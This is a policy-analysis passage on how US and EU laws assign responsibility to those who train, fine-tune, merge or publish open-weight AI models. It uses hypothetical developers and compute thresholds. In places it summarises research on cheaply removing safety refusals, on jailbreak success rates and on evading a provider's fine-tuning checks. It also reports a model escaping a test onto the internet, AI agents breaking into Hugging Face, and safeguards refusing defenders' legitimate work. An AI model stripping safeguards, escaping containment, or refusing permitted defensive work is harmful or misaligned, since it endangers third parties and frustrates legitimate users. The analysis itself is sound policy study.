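Dana, the individual in the previous example, contributed less than a millionth of the operations used to make the model she published, but she decided how it responds to a dangerous request. Many open-weight models involve more people than that. A company trains a model and publishes the weights, and someone else fine-tunes it. Another person may merge the result with a second model by averaging the two sets of weights, or compress it through quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper machines. A website then offers the finished version to users.

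Each of these people helped make the model, but none of them can answer for all of it. The company cannot recall its copies, the fine-tuner may not know what data the company used, and the website's owners may know only that the files run. Legislators have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one and who is responsible for it. The first question is still unsettled in the EU. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), the European Commission's guidelines never clearly define a model, which leaves doubt about whether the law covers some modified models.

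### One fine-tuned model under four texts

Suppose company A trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. Group B, a dozen volunteers in several countries who have not formed a company, then uses donated computing time to fine-tune the model with 10^24 operations and publishes the result. At the prices used earlier, A's run would cost about $417 million and B's about $1.4 million.

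The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". B's version is a frontier model because the law counts the operations used in both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, which total 3.01 × 10^26. But a frontier developer must also have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. B used 1% of that threshold, so it is not a frontier developer even though it has published a frontier model.

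A frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a substantially modified version of "an existing frontier model", and the clause does not specify whose model that must be. Read literally, the clause has the odd consequence that an established developer would have to publish a report if it gave A's model exactly the same fine-tuning and deployed it, while B would not.

New York copied California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law firm advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether this brings them under the law. That is more cautious than Davis Wright Tremaine's view that companies building on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

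The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced in the US Senate by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is another bill that will lapse unless it passes before the present Congress ends. It defines a developer much more broadly, as a person that "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced AI system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. B needs to meet only one of these descriptions, whatever its share of the compute. If A's model is an advanced AI system and B's changes are substantial, B is a developer, but the bill does not define "substantially". Fine-tuning that removed the model's refusals would probably qualify, but fine-tuning that taught it a newspaper's house style probably would not.

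B would then have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over material on request, including the system's training data, most of which only A has. The other verbs are just as broad. An engineer employed by A "codes" the system, and a customer who buys a copy might "own" it. MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* describes a similar approach in Colorado's SB 205, which extends developers' duties to those who "intentionally and substantially modify" AI systems. It warns that small drafting choices can decide whether a law covers a few frontier companies or nearly any business that meaningfully modifies a system.

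Under the EU's AI Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose model is someone who develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. The Act does not specify when a person who modifies a model becomes its provider, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a test. The modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change. For A's model, that threshold is 10^26, and B used a hundredth of that.

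The Commission made the threshold relative because fine-tuning a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than fine-tuning a small one. Under a fixed threshold, the same modification could make someone a provider if the model was large but not if it was small. If B cannot find out or estimate A's total, B uses a third of the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. B is below that too. But a group that used 5 × 10^24 operations would be a provider only if A kept its total secret and nobody could estimate it.

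The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Since the test is whether a change is significant, the Commission could argue that a small modification with a large effect on systemic risk makes the modifier a provider. That seems unlikely, because the Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, which it equates with exceeding the one-third threshold.

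B could still become a provider, however little it trains the model. If A clearly excludes the EU from its distribution terms, whoever builds A's model into a product and offers that product in the EU counts as the model's provider. A foreign laboratory could thus pass its duties to a small European firm that has not changed the model.

The California Legislature's vetoed bill, *SB 1047* (2024), went through several tests for modified models. The blogger thezvi explains in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that an earlier draft set the threshold at a quarter of the original compute and required developers to give modifiers the information they needed to calculate it. A version that the California Assembly analysed used a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations instead. The final bill added a cost of more than $10 million, but B falls short of the threshold in every version.

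The drafters seem to have wanted the original developer to remain responsible for cheaper modifications, and thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* read the bill that way, but the final text did not quite achieve this. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At $2 a chip-hour, $10 million pays for about 7.2 × 10^24 operations, so B's version was too cheap to count. Neither A nor B would have been clearly responsible for it as a derivative unless someone combined it with other software, which was a separate ground for counting it.

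The same texts lead to different answers for other people in the chain. In this example, C compresses B's version without further training, D runs a website that offers it to users as a chatbot, and E is a company that fine-tunes A's model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A's model is assumed to be an advanced AI system under the Senate bill, and everyone is assumed to operate commercially in the EU.

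| Who | SB 53 | Senate bill | Commission guidelines | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trains the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B, fine-tunes it with 10^24 | No | Yes, if the change is substantial | No | No |
| C, compresses B's version | No | Only if compression is a substantial change | No | No |
| D, offers it as a chatbot | No | Only if D "owns" it or changes it substantially | No, though D may be the provider of the chatbot | No |
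| E, fine-tunes A's model with 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes, if the change is substantial | Yes, at 40% of A's compute | Yes |

### Drafting the definition

The choice between "person" and "company" matters most for individuals and for groups like B. SB 53 uses "person" without defining it, and New York's amended act also applies to a "person", according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If ten volunteers each contributed 2 × 10^25 operations to a new model, the total would be 2 × 10^26, but no volunteer alone would have used more than 10^26. A California court would have to decide whether the ten together are one person. SB 1047 dealt with this by defining a person to include any "group of persons acting in concert".

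Treating the group as one person still leaves open which member must carry out the developer's duties. When a consortium develops a model, the European Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, but it may choose the consortium itself, depending on the facts. If the rule always named the coordinator, groups would have a reason not to have one. Making every contributor responsible could punish someone who only lent a chip for an evening. It would be fairer to attach the duties to the members who control the weights or decide whether to publish them. The Commission already treats control of the weights as an important factor when a customer fine-tunes a model through the original developer's servers and it is unclear which of them modified it.

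A definition can apply from the start of training or only once training has finished. SB 53 also covers compute that a developer intends to use, so the state can have a responsible party before the model exists, but regulators may have to prove what someone intended. The Senate bill applies even earlier, to anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run", which might include ordering the chips. EU law defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. However, a developer who expects to exceed the threshold for systemic risk must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this, and the Commission expects an estimate before the main run begins. Applying a definition early does little to help regulators with small modifications. Dana's run would take about two hours on one chip, so a regulator would have no time to respond before she finished.

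The definition of a developer also needs to address companies under common control. SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue to determine whether a developer is large, but its definition of a frontier developer does not mention affiliates. Suppose that one subsidiary trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a sister company continues the training with another 9 × 10^25. The result is a frontier model, but under a literal reading of the law, neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. A court might disregard the split between the companies, but the legislature could prevent the argument by counting affiliates' compute together. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes a related trick, in which a company that is barred from training on certain data creates a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning. The European guidelines make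 this harder because they count work done on the original provider's behalf as part of the original model's development.

Ownership records also help identify the developer. New York will require large frontier developers to file statements naming certain beneficial owners and to renew them at least every two years, according to Cooley. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no regime has an independent technical method for confirming reported compute, or for detecting developers who avoid a threshold by splitting training across reporting boundaries.

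EU law is the clearest about who counts as the developer when one firm trains a model for another. The customer who commissions the model and places it on the market is the provider, not the contractor. Under SB 53, each firm might claim that the other "used" the computing power, since the contractor ran the machines and the customer paid for them. The Senate bill would cover both, because the contractor codes the system and the customer owns it. Making the customer responsible discourages it from outsourcing risky work to a shell company. But the contractor knows how the training went, so a legislator who chooses the customer should also require the contractor to pass on its records.

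Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, is harder to place in the chain of developers because the new developer never uses the old model's weights. As Cooley notes, New York's March 2026 amendments dropped the RAISE Act's clause on distilled models, so the act now covers such a model only if its own training takes more than 10^26 operations.

The European Commission also leaves out the compute that went into the parent model. But it counts the operations used to generate the training text, including text the developer later discards, unless the text is publicly accessible. Suppose a developer spends 4 × 10^24 operations on training and 8 × 10^24 on generating private text. The total of 1.2 × 10^25 is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If the text were public, only the 4 × 10^24 would count, and the same model would fall below the threshold.

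For merged models, the Commission adds up the training compute of the weights that went into them. If someone merges two fine-tuned versions of Cedar's model from the previous section, the total is 8.8 × 10^24 if the shared original counts once and 1.76 × 10^25 if it counts twice. The first total is below the EU threshold and the second is above it, but the guidelines do not specify which count to use. They also do not specify how to apply the one-third rule to the person who did the merging. That person may have spent only a few minutes on a laptop, while someone else may have used a huge amount of compute to train one of the two sets of weights.

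A chain of modifiers can also escape the one-third rule. If B, C and E independently modified the model one after another, each adding just under a third of A's original compute, they would together add nearly as much compute as A's whole training run, but none of them would be a provider. A legislator could instead add up the compute from all modifications since the last version that had a responsible developer, though the last modifier would then need records from everyone before it.

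### Why a small modification can matter

Training compute measures how much calculation someone did, but it is a poor guide to how that calculation changed the model. Developers usually teach refusals near the end of training, with far fewer examples than they use in pretraining. Someone who later modifies the model can remove those refusals while leaving its knowledge intact.

Williams and colleagues review several studies of this. In one, researchers undid the safety training of open-weight models at relatively low cost while largely preserving the models' abilities. Another team used OpenAI's own service to fine-tune GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, without setting off the company's checks. A third study found that harmless, commonly used data sets can also weaken a model's safeguards, so someone modifying a model may weaken them by accident. These experiments date from 2023 and 2024,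 and developers have worked on sturdier safeguards since. The studies are therefore good evidence that the problem exists, but weak evidence of how easily anyone could do the same to a model released in 2026.

Modifiers can also make a model more capable. Davidson and colleagues, whose results the paper summarises, measured improvements made after training by how much extra training compute would have produced the same benchmark gain. Most of the methods they studied matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many matched more than a twentyfold increase. Methods that involved fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If B found a fivefold improvement, A's model would score on that benchmark as though A had used 1.5 × 10^27 operations, but B's contribution would still be a third of 1%. Some of the methods, such as giving a model a web browser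 or a program that organises its work, can add nothing to a training total.

The paper found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a downstream modification caused concrete harm. It suggests that causation is hard to prove and that journalists tend to report misuse without asking whether anyone had modified the model. Having so few cases is still a reason to avoid imposing heavy duties on everyone who modifies a model.

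The Commission had sensible reasons for its one-third rule. It expects a modification of that size to involve a lot of new data, which justifies new documentation and a new copyright policy. For safety, it argues that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how so large a modification would change the model's systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee how smaller modifications would change that risk, but removing a model's refusals is a small modification that is dangerous.

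### Who should answer for the change

One remedy is to require a capability test after any modification, whatever the modification cost. This would apply to B and to anyone who distilled A's model into a smaller one. However, a capability test may not detect that refusals have been removed, because it measures what a model can do rather than what it will do when asked. If A's engineers tested their model with refusals switched off, B's version may get the same score. The law therefore has to either require modifiers to test the safeguards too or attach separate consequences to removing them.

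The cost of testing is a weaker objection than it first appears. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), a full audit took minutes to hours of computing for the fine-tuning methods studied, and the paper concludes that access matters more than compute for such methods. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons may be more expensive, since it needs experts and restricted material. The paper also cautions that testing one trained copy does not describe the next version, so a group that retrains regularly cannot rely on a single test. Williams and colleagues add that there may be too few experts to serve every modifier, and that small firms may leave the market or ignore the rule. They would limit duties to modifiers who are likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level, and only where the duty would meaningfully reduce that risk.

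Joint responsibility would make A and B both answerable for the modified model. It would give a regulator a solvent party to pursue when B has no assets, and give A a reason to consider what B might do. But A has no control over B once the weights are public. If A had to pay for whatever strangers did with its model, it might stop publishing weights or forbid all modification, including by the hospitals and security firms that adapt models for good purposes. This is a legitimate reason for the relief from such responsibility that trade associations requested during the debate on SB 53. A legislator could compromise by holding A responsible only for changes it should have foreseen, and B for the changes it made.

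A duty to foresee changes would fall on A alone. SB 1047 included such a duty, requiring the developer's safety protocol to describe how its tests assessed the risks of later modifications. A is far better placed than B to assess those risks. It could do a fine-tuning run as large as B's for about $1.4 million, a three-hundredth of what it spent on training, and removing the refusals as a trial would cost much less. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers also leave a safety margin in their assessments and, for closed models, vet customers or limit how much fine-tuning they may do. They concede that many such measures would be impractical for open models and that no developer can predict every modification. They still expect duties on the original developer to be necessary, with duties on modifiers where those measures are not enough.

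The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, divide the work in a useful way. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* explains that a third party that substantially modifies such a system becomes its provider, but retraining counts as a substantial modification only if it was not foreseen or planned for in the initial assessment. The original provider must also, where relevant, tell the new one about known limitations and ways the system can fail. A legislator could adapt this for models by giving less weight to the size of a modification than to whether anyone has already tested its likely effects.

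Under such a rule, A would test a range of ordinary modifications before release and publish enough of the results for others to use. B would compare its fine-tuning with that range. If B had taught the model Portuguese medical vocabulary and A had tested similar changes, B could rely on A's work and publish a short note. If B had trained the model on working software exploits and A had never tested that kind of training, B would have to test the model before publishing it, even though B used only 10^24 operations. B would also have to test the model if A had tested nothing, perhaps because A is abroad and ignores the rule.

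## Applying the rule to open-weight models

Company A would have to finish its tests before publishing the weights, because afterward it could not take the model back or see who was using it. Many duties in laws for advanced AI assume that the developer still runs the model on its own servers. A developer that publishes weights can fulfill some of these duties completely and others only partly, so a legislator who wants one rule for open and closed models has to consider each duty separately.

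### Duties before and after publication

Before releasing the weights, the developer of an open-weight model can test it for dangerous abilities, let outside evaluators examine it and report the results to a regulator, just as OpenAI or Google can with their closed models. But the test should be stricter, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the model's safeguards. The developer should have to show that the model would be acceptable without the refusals, filters and account checks that the developer of a closed model can reasonably count as protection.

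The developer can also widen access in stages. It could first run the model on its own servers for a few testers, then for paying customers, and publish the weights only if months of use revealed nothing alarming. It can reverse every step except publishing the weights. A small laboratory, however, would have to pay to run a service it never meant to offer.

Another option is to filter the training data to leave out material such as detailed laboratory methods for working with dangerous viruses. This suits open-weight models because the model never learns the material, so the protection doesn't depend on training it to refuse requests. But filtering has to happen before training, so a developer that discovers a problem in the finished model has to train it again. For Cedar, the invented eight-person laboratory, that would cost about $12 million, or four times its annual revenue. Testing partly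 trained copies would sometimes reveal the problem sooner.

A developer loses most of its control over a model after publishing the weights. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA concede that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. If a law requires the developer to report safety incidents, it can report only those it hears about.

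| Duty | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Yes | Yes, but without counting removable safeguards |
| Report before release | Yes | Yes |
| Widen access in stages | Yes | Yes, until the weights are public |
| Filter training data | Yes, before training | Yes, before training |
| Monitor users | Yes | Only users of the developer's own service |
| Report incidents | Yes | Only those the developer hears about |
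| Withdraw the model | Yes | Only the developer's own upload |
| Correct the model | Yes, for all users at once | Only for users who install the new version |

A legislator can replace some of the impossible duties with smaller ones. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise businesses to check a cryptographic signature, which confirms that a file is the one its developer published. The law could require developers to provide these signatures. A signature would help a hospital avoid a tampered copy, but it would not show that the original is safe. The law could also require developers to watch public repositories for altered versions and warn users about newly discovered flaws.

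Legislators can also ban open-weight release indirectly. Gizmodo's *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump’s Safety Theater Makes No Sense* mentions a bipartisan "kill switch" bill, introduced in Congress in late July 2026, that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut off those systems. A developer gives up that ability when it publishes the weights, so applying the requirement equally to open and closed models would amount to a ban on publishing them. A legislator who wants that result should have to defend it openly.

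### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models catch up with the most capable closed models within months. The research institute Epoch AI puts the lag at about four months, using an index of general capability that combines scores from many benchmarks. The UK government's AI Security Institute measured only cyber tasks, such as exploiting software flaws, reverse-engineering code and breaking into web applications. It found that the best open Chinese models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

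Suppose a closed model first crosses a dangerous cyber threshold in January. On AISI's figures, an open model with similar skill would appear between May and August. Companies that run power grids or banks would have until then to find and fix their weak points, perhaps with the closed model's help. A government that tested only closed models would know by January to expect such an open model, but would not test it when it was released.

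Both figures describe typical lags, so a particular open model could arrive much sooner or later. They also don't measure how far open models trail in helping with biological weapons, so a legislator would need a separate test for that.

They also do not measure how well models resist misuse. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, of models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. When testers used common jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. But OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, matched or beat every DeepSeek model at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an AI agent. This supports the view of Brookings, a think tank, that open-weight models are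 not inherently less secure, at least while their safeguards remain in place.

### The August framework

The White House's testing framework covers only closed models. A company would have to limit its employees' access to the model during the review and keep detailed logs of who used it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge.

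At the August meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Evaluators would then examine nearly the same model customers will use, but a developer whose model failed would have little time to do more than adjust safeguards. This would be a bigger problem for an open model than for a closed one, which its developer can keep changing after release.

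The public cannot easily judge how the process works in practice. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive".

The White House did not answer CNN's questions about why open models were excluded, so the reasons come mostly from other people. In The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross says the administration wants to support American open-source AI. He also warns that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. His warning is an argument against compulsory rules in general, so it does not justify leaving open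 models out of a voluntary test.

Industry had campaigned hard in July. *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*, in The Indian Express, reports that on 22 July more than 200 start-ups in the Little Tech Association wrote to two senior officials to oppose an outright ban. Later that week, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter in favour of open weights. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary in the week before the framework meeting.

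Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks this campaign partly explains the exclusion. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), he writes that the campaign opposed export controls and other restrictions that officials had considered for Chinese open models. He agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt them from testing.

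The exclusion of open-weight models was a defeat for Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had called for mandatory testing of both open and closed models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the former Biden adviser Suresh Venkatasubramanian says the exclusion could give Chinese open-source companies a boost. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that the administration fears a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese models. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says a voluntary arrangement "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose developers have no reason to cooperate with Washington.

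Hoefer's explanation is convincing for Chinese developers but not for American ones. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through* lists Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama among open models, and both companies had staff at the meeting. Either company could volunteer a model as easily as OpenAI could. According to Axios, the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models "once they've been released". That assurance does not rule out testing a model before release, while its weights are still private.

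Exempting open-weight models from review could have odd results. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta intends to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy points out that the exemption would free the new version from a review that the old one might have faced. The exemption also depends on the developer's plans, because an unreleased model is neither open nor closed yet. A developer could therefore avoid review by announcing that it will publish the weights.

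Officials may have noticed the problem. According to Mitchell, they told companies at the same meeting that they were considering an extension to open models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a report in *Wired* that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier capability. Outsiders could not check whether the text had changed because it was unpublished.

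### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act gives open-source models a much narrower exemption. Normally, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. A provider is exempt from both duties if it publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and releases the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, change and redistribute it. A provider outside the EU that meets these conditions also does not have to appoint a representative there. All providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

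The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. That last duty serves little purpose once anyone can download the weights, but the others apply to open and closed models alike. An American company that published a model trained with 10^26 operations would therefore have to test it under EU law but would not be subject to the White House's review.

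"Open-weight" and "open-source" also mean different things under the Act. The European Commission's guidelines deny the open-source exemption to models whose licences forbid commercial use or require the largest users to get separate permission, and to providers that charge for the model. The Manhattan Institute found that, among open releases with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of Chinese models and 29% of American ones used Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard licences with few restrictions. Some other licences may also qualify, but on this count Chinese laboratories would benefit from the exemption more often than American ones.

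### A small laboratory's model fails a test

Suppose Cedar trains a second model, the same size as its first, and plans to publish the weights. Before it does, a university tests how much the model would help someone without specialist training produce a dangerous virus, and the result is above the limit the university had set. Cedar's users want the model for drug research and hospital records, and Cedar would still like to publish it.

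The existing rules might not stop it. The White House framework excludes open models, and the June order's classified benchmark measures cyber skills, not biology. The model was trained with 8.8 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold at which EU law presumes systemic risk, so Cedar would have no duty to test for biological dangers. The Commission could still designate the model as a systemic risk, but it would first have to learn of the university's result.

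MacCarthy would give Cedar's model the same test as a closed one and ban it if it failed. He argues that a company should reduce foreseeable risks whether or not it later releases the weights, because releasing them is a separate business decision. This principle is attractive for a rule that binds everyone because it removes any advantage from choosing one form of release over the other.

A common objection is that such a test would be pointless, because people who want to misuse the model will remove its safeguards. MacCarthy answers that closed models can lose their safeguards too, and that this is no reason to omit them. He is right to want safeguards in both, but open models carry more risk. A company that finds a customer misusing a closed model can shut the account, whereas Cedar would probably never find out about the misuse. Since users can remove the safeguards, evaluators should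 test Cedar's model with them off. If the model is too dangerous without them, a ban on publication is easier to justify than it would be for a closed model with the same score.

Enforcing the ban is harder. MacCarthy expects it to work mainly through the businesses that host models and rent out computers. He accepts that some people would still get copies, as with other illegal goods, but thinks most companies and ordinary users would stay away. That would help less against biological threats, where a single determined group might be enough to cause a disaster.

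Anthropic's stated position, written by Amodei, also favours mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models and opposes banning open weights as a category. He worries that capable models may help attackers quickly turn viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while defence takes years. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US government's crash programme for Covid-19 vaccines, as an example of how slow defence would be even in the best case. He presents this risk as a question for testing to settle, not as an established fact.

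Someone has run the test on Cedar's model, and the result supports Amodei's worry. His other two proposals, tighter controls on chips for authoritarian governments and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, would not affect Cedar, which is not in an authoritarian country and did not copy anyone's model. A testing requirement also needs a consequence for failure, because without one Cedar could publish the weights along with the bad result.

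Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from restrictions on competitors that give theirs away. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, call this regulatory capture, meaning that established companies shape the rules to keep rivals out. The charge would be strongest if tests were slow or expensive for Cedar but easy for Anthropic. The government's testing centre, CAISI (recently renamed CAISSI), may not be able to prevent that. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

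Free tools could reduce the cost. On 1 December NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tests and improvements that developers can download, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. But the risk categories behind it are cybersecurity, data protection, content, human and AI interaction, and bias. Cedar might find some biological questions under "content", but it would probably still need specialists to judge whether the model's answers would work.

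The signatories of the July industry letter would oppose a general prohibition based on Cedar's failure. In the copy Microsoft published, they concede that developers cannot control released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that many independent teams will find more flaws than one company can, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. OpenAI signed later, but Anthropic did not, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

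An incident in July is also good evidence for the letter's argument about defence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff asked frontier models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they could run on their own servers. A rule keeping such models off the internet would have left Hugging Face with fewer tools. However, the closed models' developers could have solved the same problem by giving verified defenders wider access.

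Open-weight models can also save money. The European bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. The Business Software Alliance made a similar case to lawmakers in December, citing lower costs across many industries, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026). These savings are a strong argument against banning open models as a class, but they do not show that anyone needs this particular model, since a bank's engineers can use one that passed.

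The argument about defence is also weaker for biology than for software. A company can fix a flaw in its program within days and send the fix to every customer, but nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine that quickly. If Cedar's model helps attackers and vaccine researchers equally, the attackers may still finish years earlier.

A more direct defence of Cedar is that the test exaggerates the danger. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that text is not the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, which also requires practical skill, a laboratory, materials, equipment and a way past the companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. It adds that closed models can already provide much of the same text, and that foreign open models will remain available whatever the United States does.

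This is a good reason to examine what the university measured. MacCarthy mentions that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and got an answer. The anecdote does not show whether the answer was correct or whether Yoon could have acted on it. A score on written questions has the same weakness. If the university compared how novices performed in a laboratory with and without the model, the result would be much harder to dismiss.

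Testing the claim that dangerous help is already available also requires a comparison. If an equally capable open model has been online for a year, Cedar's release adds little risk. A legislator who accepts that argument should compare each new model with what was available before it, and also keep a fixed upper limit on the permitted risk. Otherwise each developer could publish something slightly more dangerous than the last model, and the permitted risk would keep rising without anyone deciding to raise it.

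Other proposals assign each duty to whoever controls the relevant decision. Cedar chooses the training data and decides whether to publish, a modifier decides what to change, and a hospital that installs the model decides who may use it and which filters to add. Microsoft and NVIDIA take a similar view in their joint paper, advising businesses that run open-weight models to supply the monitoring and safeguards that a closed model's provider would handle. Under such a rule, nobody has a duty they cannot carry out, and Cedar would not have to answer for a hospital that left patient records exposed.

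The same principle gives Cedar nearly all of the responsibility for preventing the model's use in making a biological weapon. A person who wants to make a virus would run the model privately and would be very unlikely to install filters that block their own requests. Cedar's decision to publish is the last decision a law-abiding person controls before the model reaches them. A rule based on control should therefore give Cedar a demanding duty when it decides whether to publish, even if the rule leaves most later duties to others.

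That duty can allow options between publishing a model in full and withholding it. A regulator could link the form of release to the assessed risk, letting a low-risk model be published immediately and keeping a more dangerous one on servers whose operator can watch for misuse. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, responding to Anthropic's proposals, recommends rules based on capability, risk and enforceable controls instead of openness alone. It also warns that restrictions may favour large companies and will not keep sophisticated actors from getting powerful models.

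Cedar could then offer the model to hospitals through its own servers, with the biological functions limited, or give the weights to a few vetted laboratories under contract. The second option is riskier because a single leak would end Cedar's control over the weights. Cedar could also filter its data and train a safer version, but that would cost $12 million, which might be too much. This approach works better here than a simple pass or fail because it preserves most of the model's uses. But it depends heavily on the quality of the assessment, and a regulator would need to tell developers the limits before they started training.

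The Manhattan Institute wants to increase the supply of models that pass. Leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust liability when they cooperate on security, including against theft and distillation. The Institute would require any laboratory that accepted this protection to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers now turn to Chinese models partly because American releases are irregular and hard to plan around. From February 2025 to February 2026, Chinese models made up 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face, and American models made up 36.5%.

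Under the deal, a model that failed as Cedar's did would stay unpublished, though a fixed schedule could put pressure on evaluators to pass the next one. The Institute admits that few models may be both capable enough to compete and safe enough to publish. The deal would not bind Cedar, which could decline it because an eight-person laboratory has little use for antitrust protection. But if a company such as Alder had to publish a safe, capable model every few months, the hospitals and drug researchers waiting for Cedar's model might use that one instead.

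## Covering universities, independent researchers and small groups

Cedar has eight employees, and probably none of them is a compliance officer. A university laboratory may consist of a professor and four students, and a person working at home has only evenings and weekends. If a rule requires three weeks of paperwork from each of them, some will give up useful work and others will carry on without telling anyone.

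A legislator can exempt universities, independent researchers and small groups, give them lighter duties, or have someone else do the expensive part of compliance. An exemption is the simplest to write, but it usually depends on a fact about the developer, such as a university post, that may have little to do with how dangerous the model is.

### Duties for a developer without staff

SB 53 places a light duty on frontier developers below the revenue line. They must publish the short report described earlier, but a model card, which many developers already publish with their models, is enough if it contains the required items. They can leave out trade secrets and security details if they explain why and keep the full text for five years.

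The form for reporting a critical safety incident has only four items: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The deadline is usually 15 days, but it is 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a small laboratory could have its weights stolen and not have to report it until someone was hurt or killed.

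Small developers might overlook their duties to employees. SB 53 prohibits every frontier developer from silencing or punishing employees responsible for managing safety risks who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to their managers. Developers must also tell those employees about their rights, for example in a yearly written notice. An employee who wins a lawsuit over a violation can recover legal fees. Such a lawsuit appears to be the only specific remedy in SB 53 against a small frontier developer, because the law's civil penalty applies only to large ones.

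Even specialists can confuse the requirements for the two tiers. *California's SB 53*, a think tank summary from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes risk-assessment summaries as part of every frontier developer's report, but the statute requires them only from large developers. A start-up relying on it might do weeks of unnecessary work. An official one-page form for the lower tier would prevent this at almost no cost.

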